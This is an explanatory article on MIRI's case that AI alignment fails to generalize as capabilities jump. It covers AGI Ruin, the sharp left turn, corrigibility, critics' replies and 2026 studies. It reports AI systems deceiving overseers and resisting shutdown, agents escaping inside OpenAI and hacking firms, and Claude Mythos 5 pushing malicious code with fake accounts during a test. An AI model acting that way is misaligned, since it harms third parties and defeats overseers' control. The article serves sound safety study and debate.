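# MIRI's view that alignment is hard because of generalization and capability jumps

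## What MIRI claims, and the texts that set it out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers think that getting an AI system to behave well during training is the easier part of making it safe, and that the hard part is keeping that behaviour once the system's abilities extend far beyond its training. They expect that if anyone uses today's methods to build an AI much more capable than people, it will kill everyone.

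Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have done most to set this view out. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and founded LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate has taken place. The Decoder's *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies Researchers Warn* describes him as a central figure in the Rationalist community. Soares, a former Google engineer, is MIRI's president. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he stopped saving for retirement because he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

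### The basic terms

Suppose someone learns to drive only on the quiet streets of one town, in daylight, with an instructor in the passenger seat. Those streets and conditions are the *training distribution*, the range of situations in which the learning took place. A motorway at night in snow is well outside it, or "out of distribution". *Generalization* is how the lessons from town carry over to the motorway.

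Two things might carry over from lessons to driving alone, and one can carry over without the other. The first is skill at steering, braking and reading traffic, which corresponds to an AI system's *capabilities*, meaning what it can do regardless of its aims. The second is the learner's care over pedestrians and speed limits, which corresponds to *alignment*. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. With the instructor watching, a learner who cares about safety drives much like one who cares only about passing the test. The difference shows later, when both know how to drive and are driving alone.

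Developers train today's AI systems by *gradient descent*, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers step by step to reduce its error on the training tasks. MIRI is concerned with the systems that come after these, first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and then *superintelligence*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

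### The claim in its authors' terms

In a 2022 post, Soares wrote that he finds the hard parts of the problem more technical than moral, because he thinks working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than deciding what to aim it at. He grants that writing down the nature of goodness by hand is hopeless, but says developers could in principle point a system at some process for finding out what humans value. He considers even that too ambitious for a first AGI deployed under time pressure, and recommends giving it a simple, limited goal.

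Yudkowsky uses a test case to show that alignment is hard even when the task involves little moral philosophy. The task is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying at that scale takes a very capable system. If the system makes the strawberries and not something else, its developers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, either it is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets its operators correct it or shut it down, or it has learned a very detailed human sense of what "doing nothing" is. Soares considers both directing the system and getting it to stop to be among the core problems of the field.

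Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that developers cannot simply train a system until it behaves as intended, whatever training method they use. They cannot let it do something lethal, penalize it and try again, so they must teach it alignment in safe conditions, while it is too weak to do great harm, and what it learns must still hold in dangerous conditions. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would also be too expensive. He adds that greater intelligence itself changes the situation, because a more capable system has options, in the world and in its own reasoning, that a weaker one lacks. A problem may therefore not appear in the weaker system, or may return after a first patch.

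This argument sets an unusually low safety standard for "alignment". Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some huge engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. If anyone at all survives, he writes, "you solved alignment". Soares adopts the same threshold for calling a system safe. The system must also be able to do the huge task, so a chatbot that hurts nobody does not qualify.

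Yudkowsky and Soares both reject stronger positions that readers attribute to them. Yudkowsky does not ask for "provable" alignment, a perfect match with human values or certainty that nobody will die, and Soares calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly. Neither thinks the problem is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work. He compares today's alignment methods to sigmoid functions, which most neural networks used for decades. Sigmoids are fragile and pass training signals poorly through many layers, and researchers eventually found that the very simple function max(x, 0) worked much better.

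Soares denies that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and compares it to the normal work of mastering a scientific field. This is somewhat at odds with Yudkowsky's phrase "lethally difficult", but the two mostly agree on where the trouble lies. They think that time is short and that researchers must succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the *first critical try*, the first operation of a system capable enough that a failure of alignment could not be undone. Soares adds that almost nobody is working on the hard parts. MIRI's pessimism is therefore a forecast about a field on its present course. A critic could answer it without showing that alignment is easy, by showing that ordinary trial and error will keep working for long enough.

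### The two essays of 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) opens *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the later book, with this episode. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, after failing several times to write something better, and describes it as a poorly organized list of individual rants. It has three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1 to separate them from the main list, followed by 43 numbered items.

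| Items | Part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | A | Why someone must solve the problem at full strength and within a time limit |
| 10–15 | B.1 | The "distributional leap" from safe training to dangerous use |
| 16–24 | B.2 | Why training a system on a target does not make it pursue that target |
| 25–33 | B.3 | Why inspecting a system's workings or outputs falls short |
| 34–36 | B.4 | Schemes for playing AIs off against each other or confining them |
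| 37–43 | C | The poor state of the alignment field |

The argument about generalization is in parts B.1 and B.2. Item 21 ends with what Yudkowsky labels the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Other items matter less to this argument, and a reader could doubt his scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email and builds nanomachines (item 2) and still accept item 21. Yudkowsky writes that some of his analysis is certain to be mistaken, though correcting the mistakes would not necessarily make the outlook more hopeful.

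Part A does supply one premise that the rest relies on. Yudkowsky argues that a weak, safe AI is no solution because within a year or two someone else will build a strong one. The first to build a strong AI must use it for a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His deliberately exaggerated example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. In his argument, the need for such an act forces out developers who could otherwise stay within the range where their alignment methods are known to work.

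Yudkowsky wrote the 2022 list for insiders, who he assumed already accepted *orthogonality* and *instrumental convergence*. Orthogonality is the idea that a system of any intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals tend to require the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. MIRI has since published a revised version on its own site that explains both ideas at the start and replaces the term "pivotal act" with "pivotal use".

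In a post published within weeks of the list, Soares turns the central result into a prediction. He expects that a team will at some point have a system that starts to work really well in domains far from its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the *sharp left turn*, and thinks that the system's alignment will predictably fail to generalize to those domains. He has in mind the system gaining whatever it is that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He doesn't think it must rewrite itself to become smarter, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

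He invents a developer called OpenMind to show what this would look like from inside a company. Its staff train AIs in video games and simulations, and find that the systems follow objectives given in plain English. They also train the systems to accept removal from a game when certain characters order it, and the systems answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. When one system then takes the turn, what it learned about reasoning accurately carries over to the new domains, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down.

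On this account, everything OpenMind observed before the turn was true but uninformative. Soares recognises that critics may call this view unfalsifiable. He replies that he is naming in advance some results that should not reassure anyone, such as language models doing well on moral questions. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the thresholds, but expects to know them when he sees them. This makes the prediction hard to test, and he concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

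### The book and its first anniversary

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, quotes their assurance that they do not mean this as hyperbole and describes such absolute statements as a little off-putting.

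Like the disclaimers in 2022, the condition leaves open that people could one day build a superintelligence safely, with different techniques and a better understanding. It is also vague, because "remotely like" and "present understanding" don't specify how much the methods would have to change before the prediction no longer applied.

The book presents MIRI's older technical case to people who have never read an AI forum. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it is meant to cover the whole core argument on its own, with an online supplement for objections and details. The proposed remedy has changed most. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the world could not just decide not to build AGI, and that restraint by the big developers would only buy time unless progress in hardware and software halted everywhere. The book and MIRI's other recent writing call on the public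 and governments to support roughly such a halt. MIRI reported in 2025 that members of Congress had told its staff the book affected their thinking. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose MIRI's view, respond to the book in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* and say it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for that view.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on 16 September 2026, exactly a year after the book came out. They called the book an instant bestseller and recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress. They also wrote that by March 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation state. In their account, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. OpenAI disclosed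 this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

These incidents partly fit the thesis. Agents coordinated to do things their developers had not intended. It is less clear that their alignment held in training and then failed to generalize, because training that rewards finishing a task by any means could produce the same behavior without a jump in capability. The developers also found out, though late, and could still act on what they learned. MIRI expects that developers will not get this second chance with a powerful enough system.

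### Human judgment as one difficulty among several

Many researchers, unlike MIRI, think alignment becomes hard only when AI systems produce work that people can no longer assess, such as a million lines of code or a novel scientific plan. On this view, as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, developers can train on those judgments and get roughly what they want.

Yudkowsky accepts that this is a serious problem and devotes several items of his list to it. Human approval does not reliably show that an output is good, because deceiving the human also earns approval (item 18). People who rate outputs make systematic errors, so a system that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would have learned the errors too (item 20). A system smarter than its operators considers possibilities they cannot check, and its outputs take effect through a world they do not fully understand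 (items 28 and 29). He argues that using only plans humans can verify would not avoid the problem. If people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that domain, and too weak for a pivotal act (item 30).

MIRI would expect failure even if the overseer never misjudged an output in training. Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that training on an exact target does not produce a system that pursues that target in new circumstances. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors for *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is success at passing on one's genes, counting those that relatives carry. This process had no rater to fool, since genes either spread or did not, but humans still invented contraception.

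The case would be different if an overseer could also vet every action after deployment, but item 30 denies that people can do this, so the two difficulties are connected. The disagreement matters in practice because, if judging outputs were the only obstacle, AI assistants that help people judge might remove it. That is one of the hopes behind *automated alignment research*, the plan, which OpenAI adopted, to use AI systems to do the research needed to align stronger ones.

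### Three claims and how they depend on each other

The 2022 essays run several predictions together. In August of that year four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pulled them apart. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, found three main claims:

1. Capabilities will generalize far. Some AI system will perform impressively in many new domains without any training or tuning for them.
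2. Alignment techniques that worked before will stop working as this happens.
3. Humans will not be able to step in, either to prevent the change or to align the system during it.

On this model, catastrophe requires all three conditions. Without the first, AI systems stay close to what their developers trained them for, and the old alignment methods are never tested in the hard case. If the first holds but the second does not, the system becomes very capable but still does what its developers intend. If the first two hold but the third does not, people see the failure, switch the system off and try something else. Alignment would then be the normal scientific problem that Soares describes, because researchers could try again after a failure.

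Vika and colleagues list two further ideas separately: that capabilities in different domains will generalize at the same time, and that this will happen in a sudden jump. Neither follows from the first claim, since a system could come to generalize far over several years, one field after another. Speed matters mostly for the third claim, because a sudden change leaves people less time to notice and respond. The third claim could still be true if the change were slow, because people might see it happening but not know how to fix it, or competition might keep them from stopping.

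Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable already accepts the first claim, but can still dispute MIRI's conclusion in two ways. They can argue that alignment will generalize along with capabilities, which depends on how training shapes a system. Or they can argue that failures will be early and mild enough for people to correct, which depends as much on companies and governments as on the technology.

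## Why capabilities are expected to generalize further than alignment

Training shapes both what a system believes about the world and what it aims for. Yudkowsky expects the beliefs to generalize beyond training far better than the aims, because errors about the world show up as mistakes, while errors about the goal often don't (item 21 of the list on MIRI's site).

Suppose developers train a system to design bridges in a simulator. If it overestimates the strength of steel, its bridges fall down, its error rises and gradient descent changes the network. The corrected estimate also helps with cranes and ships. But the system could have correct beliefs and a slightly wrong goal, such as designing bridges that pass the simulator's checks when the developers wanted bridges that people can safely cross. As long as the checks are good, both goals lead to the same designs and the same error, so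 gradient descent doesn't correct the goal.

Training still affects goals. A system that aimed to collapse bridges would score badly, and training would change it. The argument concerns goals that match the intended one throughout the training distribution but differ from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks there are an unlimited number of such goals.

A capable system that acts on a false belief after training sees its plan fail, and has reason to fix the belief whatever its goal is. If its goal differs from the one its developers had in mind, it sees no failure, because the plan worked by its own standard. A sceptic could answer that beliefs have the same problem as goals, since training can't correct a false belief that makes no difference during training, but the system can still correct such a belief later, when acting on it makes a plan fail. Soares finds the same difference between beliefs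 and goals in clever people, who are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but have no wish to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

### The simple core and the free parameter

In item 22, Yudkowsky also claims that a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists rather than only a large collection of unrelated special skills.

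Soares describes this structure as an "attractor well", a basin that a ball rolls into from many starting points. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply to every sum about bags of apples. A system that developers push far enough slides into the basin. It doesn't need to go deep to become broadly capable, since humans are far from ideal reasoners and still outperform chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks.

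The system's goal is a free parameter in this basin. Similarly, better maps and faster route-finding in a car's navigation software help a driver reach any address, but don't affect which address the driver enters. Soares sees no comparable basin that would draw a system's goal towards the one its developers prefer.

This seems the least secure step in the argument. The two authors infer the simple core largely from humans, whose minds evolved for a very different life but turned out to be good at physics. Neither author derives it from a theory or measures it. Alignment may also have a basin of its own, around modest aims such as deferring to the operators and having little impact, since seeing that killing everyone is bad doesn't take a subtle grasp of ethics. In a follow-up post, Soares accepts that such aims are simpler than human values as a whole, but replies that developers would still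 need a way to make a system act on them.

### Why corrigibility would come under pressure

The argument so far is that nothing holds the goal in place. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about corrigibility, that competent reasoning pushes against it. In item 23 he writes that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and the same goes for almost any other goal. MIRI's researchers looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself, and they didn't find one.

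In item 24, Yudkowsky compares two kinds of AI that developers might try to build. A "Sovereign" would want exactly what people would want on fuller reflection, so developers could safely leave it alone, but he thinks human values are too complicated to teach on the first try. A corrigible AI would have imperfect goals but accept correction. He considers this approach less hopeless but still unworkable, and compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, then asking it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Training may produce that answer on familiar questions, but a system that has learned the rules will tend to follow them on unfamiliar ones.

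The comparison works only if avoiding shutdown resembles a law of arithmetic, as it does for a system that evaluates every action by its long-run results. A system that first checked whether an action was permitted could accept shutdown without contradicting anything else it had learned.

### What survives at OpenMind

Soares's fictional company OpenMind, where all the alignment training appears to work, shows how these steps are supposed to combine.

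| What OpenMind trains | What the staff observe | What Soares expects after the sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely | The error goes away | Survives, as part of thinking accurately |
| Pursuing objectives given in English | Simple training is enough | Fails, and the staff can no longer direct the system |
| Letting certain characters remove it from a game | It complies | Fails, because staying switched on helps with most goals |
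| Not strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, as practice in having little impact | It holds back | Fails, because resources help with most goals |
| Giving correct answers to moral dilemmas | It does as well as on other questions | Offers little evidence either way about how the system will act |

The staff could use the same methods for the first and third properties with equal success. But the system's other work keeps reinforcing accurate thinking, while accepting removal interferes with that work. Once the system starts to avoid shutdown, it will also deceive the staff if that is useful.

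On the moral dilemmas, Soares points out that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he doesn't think this makes an intellectually enhanced chimpanzee more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of its genes. Because Soares made OpenMind up, the example clarifies his argument but isn't evidence for it.

### Would a perfect training signal help?

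In an imagined conversation with the researcher Vivek Hebbar, Soares considers whether OpenMind's staff trained on the wrong things. He warns that he may be misrepresenting Hebbar's real views. The imagined Hebbar supposes that developers can correctly judge the consequences of every action. Each training step would then teach the system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, and developers could keep going until the system was both capable and aligned.

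Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's cognitive gains come from training. Much of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks, not genes. He expects a capable AI to pick up abilities outside training too, with each gain making the next one easier, but he sees nothing in that process that would improve its goal.

This argument differs from the one in item 16, where Yudkowsky argues that even exact training doesn't produce a system with the right goal. Soares could grant that training does fairly well and still expect failure if enough of the learning happens outside it. Critics could reply that if developers keep supervising and retraining a system as it learns, most of its gains might come with some correction of its aims. Soares thinks this assumes the hard problem away, but whether it does depends on how people will build and use these systems, which his argument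 can't establish.

### The lesson from evolution

MIRI treats human evolution as a case where this has already happened. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Modern people do have the concept, but as Soares notes, they didn't start pursuing fitness once they were able to. They invented contraception, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

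The alignment researcher Quintin Pope objects that the leap in human capabilities had causes that AI training lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic change reaches the next generation. Human culture let each generation start from what the last one had learned, so a huge amount of learning was no longer wasted. AI developers have no similar waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope also denies that modern human values are an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Each person learns afresh from their own rewards, so he compares a hunter-gatherer and an office worker to two separate training runs.

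Yudkowsky anticipated this sort of objection in item 15, where he predicts that readers will find reasons why the lesson doesn't carry over to gradient descent, for instance that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. He answers that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that such readers give more weight to cases where that did not happen. He adds that farming did not cause the failure. It came much later, with contraception, which arrived along with a burst of other technology that was very fast by evolution's standards.

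A single case does deserve some weight, but this reply doesn't address Pope's objection, which is about what caused that case. If the waste of learned knowledge explains the human leap, then the absence of that waste in AI training matters, however unusual the human example is. Pope's objection is weaker against item 21, because a training process can fail to distinguish two goals whether or not evolution ever did.

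### The opposite thesis, and an attempt to reconcile the two

Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, think that alignment will generalize *further* than capabilities. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) summarizes their argument that people find it much easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. On this view, an AI that had learned human preferences would have guidance even about things nobody can do yet, and it could ask when it was unsure.

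Byrnes thinks this is fine for a system with a robust motive to be obedient or helpful. As he sees it, MIRI worries that the motive may not stay robust once a system starts to learn on its own, by generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep producing options and ways of thinking that its training never covered.

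Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he imagines a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them an aversion to injury, a taste for sugar and other sensible drives, tests them in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. She chose every drive deliberately, as AI developers might, and the result still surprises her. It is less clear whether it should disappoint her. Byrnes notes that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think evolution did fairly well with humans, who haven't died out and mostly still want children.

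Ev also stayed away for the whole 100,000 years, which AI developers don't have to do. Byrnes uses this difference to reconcile the two theses. If people take part in nearly every step, they can say what they think of each new option as it comes up, and alignment can keep pace with capabilities. If a system works alone for a long time, it has to rely on motives it acquired before those options existed. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects people to build systems that work alone in this way.

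In early 2025, before AI systems began proving long-standing conjectures, he also argued that evidence from the models of the time couldn't settle the dispute, because they didn't yet learn in this open-ended way. He allowed that unreleased models might be starting to learn this way.

### How human-like a safe AI has to be

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, discusses AI motives in a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He agrees with them that AIs built with current methods will probably have somewhat alien drives, and that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he argues that developers only need a system that follows instructions and rejects options for "rogue" behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

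The motive he has in mind applies to actions, not outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie today, even to avoid telling five lies later. An AI could similarly check whether an action follows its instructions now, and accept shutdown even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. The comparison with 222 + 222 = 555 would not apply to such a system.

Carlsmith thinks AIs with strange motives might still be adequate, just as image classifiers make mistakes no human would make but are reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. He adds that AIs learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, whereas natural selection could not have aimed people at genetic fitness, a concept they lacked until recently. He also argues that people who treat bad AI behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should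 take good behaviour in such situations into account.

Carlsmith's hope has limits, because users will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over several years, and a system that pursues a result hard enough tends to find any harmful route its rules don't block. The rules protect people less as the system gains more routes. Carlsmith is mostly hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which people can still partly confine. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. He and MIRI are therefore partly talking about different systems, and much depends on whether the intermediate ones can help people enough before the stronger ones arrive.

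### What researchers measured in 2026

Researchers can't yet experiment on systems far more capable than today's, but they can check whether more capable systems automatically do what people intend. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "task alignment", which means finding out which task a user has in mind. This is narrower than alignment in MIRI's sense because it doesn't concern the system's motives.

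Researchers gave 14 models vague requests in shopping, professional work and command-line programming. A second language model, which knew the full task, played the user and revealed more details as the conversation went on. The tested model could ask questions before committing itself, and the researchers checked which of 15 candidate tasks it ranked first. Guessing at random would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. With the vaguest requests, the models averaged 22 per cent in shopping, 28 per cent in professional work and 32 per cent in programming. In a small shopping test with more specific requests, human participants reached 48 per cent and the best model 36.9 per cent. The models' main weakness was asking questions. When they read conversations that humans had conducted, their median score roughly doubled, to 49.5 per cent.

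All 14 models were about equally good at the shopping task once they knew what it was, but differed almost threefold in how well they identified it. In the other two domains, capability explained 43 and 50 per cent of the variation between models, while a component unrelated to capability explained 39 per cent. So a capable model doesn't automatically understand what people want. This only weakly supports MIRI's view, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable system to understand its developers' intentions but not share them, whereas a model that misreads a shopper has failed to understand. Dai and colleagues also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and further training improved the one model they tried it on, so more reasoning or training may close some of the gap.

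Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, came closer to the question of goals. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained copies of four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on one value each and measured how each copy's behaviour changed on the others. The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

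The wording of the values barely predicted what would carry over. Similarity between two descriptions had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effect, compared with 0.45 for similarity between the network's internal activations as it applied the values. The first result should concern developers who specify an AI's values in writing. The second suggests that the side effects follow a pattern that researchers can partly detect before training. But Liu and colleagues tested whether training on one value carries over to another, not whether a value survives when the same system becomes much more capable, which is what MIRI doubts.

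In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that on unfamiliar inputs, models often stayed useful while their safety declined more sharply than their usefulness. This resembles the failure MIRI predicts, but at today's level of ability.

### What Mythos 5 called harmful and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according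 to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

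Soares's warning about moral dilemmas applies to a real system in this case. A model can give the right answer about harm and still do the harmful thing, so developers can't rely on its answers to predict its conduct. However, the incident doesn't show a sharp left turn, because no sudden gain in ability broke a previously sound motive. The replay also can't show whether a much more capable system would have the same gap between answers and conduct, a wider one or none.

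Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training improved or because the models were aware of being tested. If training explains the improvement, developers made a real failure less common within a few months, which is some reason to expect alignment to keep up with capabilities for a while. If the models behaved well because they recognized a test, researchers have learned little about how the models would behave elsewhere, and would learn even less from a more capable system that was better at recognizing tests.

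## Whether capabilities will jump, and whether the argument needs a jump

How abruptly capabilities grow matters because people can correct a slow, visible failure more easily than a sudden one. Soares expects a jump, called the sharp left turn, in which an AI system gains whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, whether or not it improves itself.

People often tell Soares that a government or large company would have a slightly weaker AI first, and could use it to keep the dangerous one in check. He answers that natural selection also worked continuously, yet it produced one species that broke sharply from earlier trends. Humans with machines far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo carried. He lists the usual replies, for example that humans won through culture and that nothing growing up inside an existing culture could repeat the feat, but he doesn't argue against them.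 In the post, he offers little support for a jump beyond this analogy and the "attractor well".

### What a jump would do to safeguards

Suppose a company relies on ten safeguards, and each works only if the system can't do something, such as recognize a test or persuade an engineer to do it a favour. If the system's abilities grow slowly, these conditions fail one by one, and the staff can repair one safeguard while the other nine still work. In item 15 of his list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capability to break many such conditions at about the same time.

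Yudkowsky also doubts that the worst problems will appear early enough to study. One of them is a system that behaves well to fool its developers. Lacking other evidence, he guesses in item 13 that this problem falls about midway in the order in which problems appear, so around half of them would first appear after systems had begun to deceive people. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them realistically and find fixes that still worked outside the laboratory. In item 14 he gives an example that may be impossible to reproduce, because a system can't seriously consider overthrowing its operators until it expects to win.

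Late discovery is dangerous because alignment has to work on the *first critical try* (item 3). Yudkowsky's examples of a critical system include one that can reach the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines, and one that can manipulate people like machinery and has any two-way contact with them. If such a system is misaligned, he expects everyone to die, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He also accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand.

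Only one of these problems, the simultaneous failure of safeguards, requires a sudden gain in ability. Even if AI systems gradually become able to overpower people, there will be a first time someone runs one that can.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Item 3 of Yudkowsky's list doesn't make the second claim, though items 13 and 14 come close to it.

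Christiano sees no reason why developers would have to keep a system aligned through one big leap in intelligence, since they can continue training it as its intelligence gradually rises. He also doubts that a very capable AI could appear without warning after hiding its abilities, because developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and gradient descent selects against any that perform below their ability. Before an AI can build nanotechnology, another will have done something slightly less impressive. He expects self-improvement to look like AI systems doing research much as people do, with no special threshold. By the time they can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

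In response to item 13, he argues that if people fail to solve deception, they die regardless of what other problems they would have found, and if they do solve it, they can study those problems. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's estimate of the order in which problems appear. It is a weaker reply to item 14, because a system that has never had a realistic chance of taking over may not be hiding anything about what it would do with one.

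Christiano acknowledges that he presents most of these disagreements without supporting arguments. Despite his gradualism, he thought an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, and saw a real chance that AI would go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within months. He also worried that companies could sell useful products without solving alignment, so failures might not force them to solve it in time. His gradualism was mostly a claim that people would have intermediate systems to learn from, though not necessarily many years to do so.

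Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, with a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He thinks AI could take over all of AI research in several months to several years. Within six months after that, he writes, algorithms could improve more than they have since the Transformer, the network design used in today's language models, was introduced almost a decade ago. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

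His emphasis has changed along with his timing. In 2022 he said it was wrong to argue that self-improvement quickly leads to a lethal situation, because AI would speed up alignment research too. He now stresses that an intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and rapidly raise the stakes. He also cites recent incidents as evidence that training agents to maximize reward may lead them to undermine human control.

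But he still describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do research, and he doesn't predict a break in the curve. He puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and warns that these are rough subjective beliefs. He also thinks developers can do a lot to reduce the risk. MIRI is far more pessimistic, though both now expect that AI progress could be very fast.

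### Whether the argument survives smooth progress

People in this dispute use "jump" to mean three different things. In a sudden jump, capabilities go from one level to a much higher one with no systems in between. In a fast but continuous rise, systems exist at every level, but each level lasts only weeks or months. In a threshold effect, capabilities rise smoothly but their consequences change abruptly.

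*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates threshold effects with nuclear fission. As engineers add uranium, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces rises smoothly, but once it passes one, the reaction runs away instead of dying out. The supplement makes a similar point about human brains, which grew in small steps to three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains without gaining an extra module for engineering. Nobody knows which change mattered most, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold.

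According to the supplement, thresholds are a reason to act early, but the conclusion doesn't depend on how fast AIs improve. It requires only that they keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, argues in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book, that people will have more than one shot at aligning AI if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the book's claim that failure is certain holds only if future systems differ so radically from current ones that studying current ones is useless, and that the book barely defends this premise.

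Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. People already have spacecraft and relevant experience, but they still get only one chance to deflect it, because a miss kills everyone. He welcomes the practice on easier problems that gradual progress would allow, but he says it wouldn't give researchers a second try at the hard one. He adds that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much until it has taken over, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

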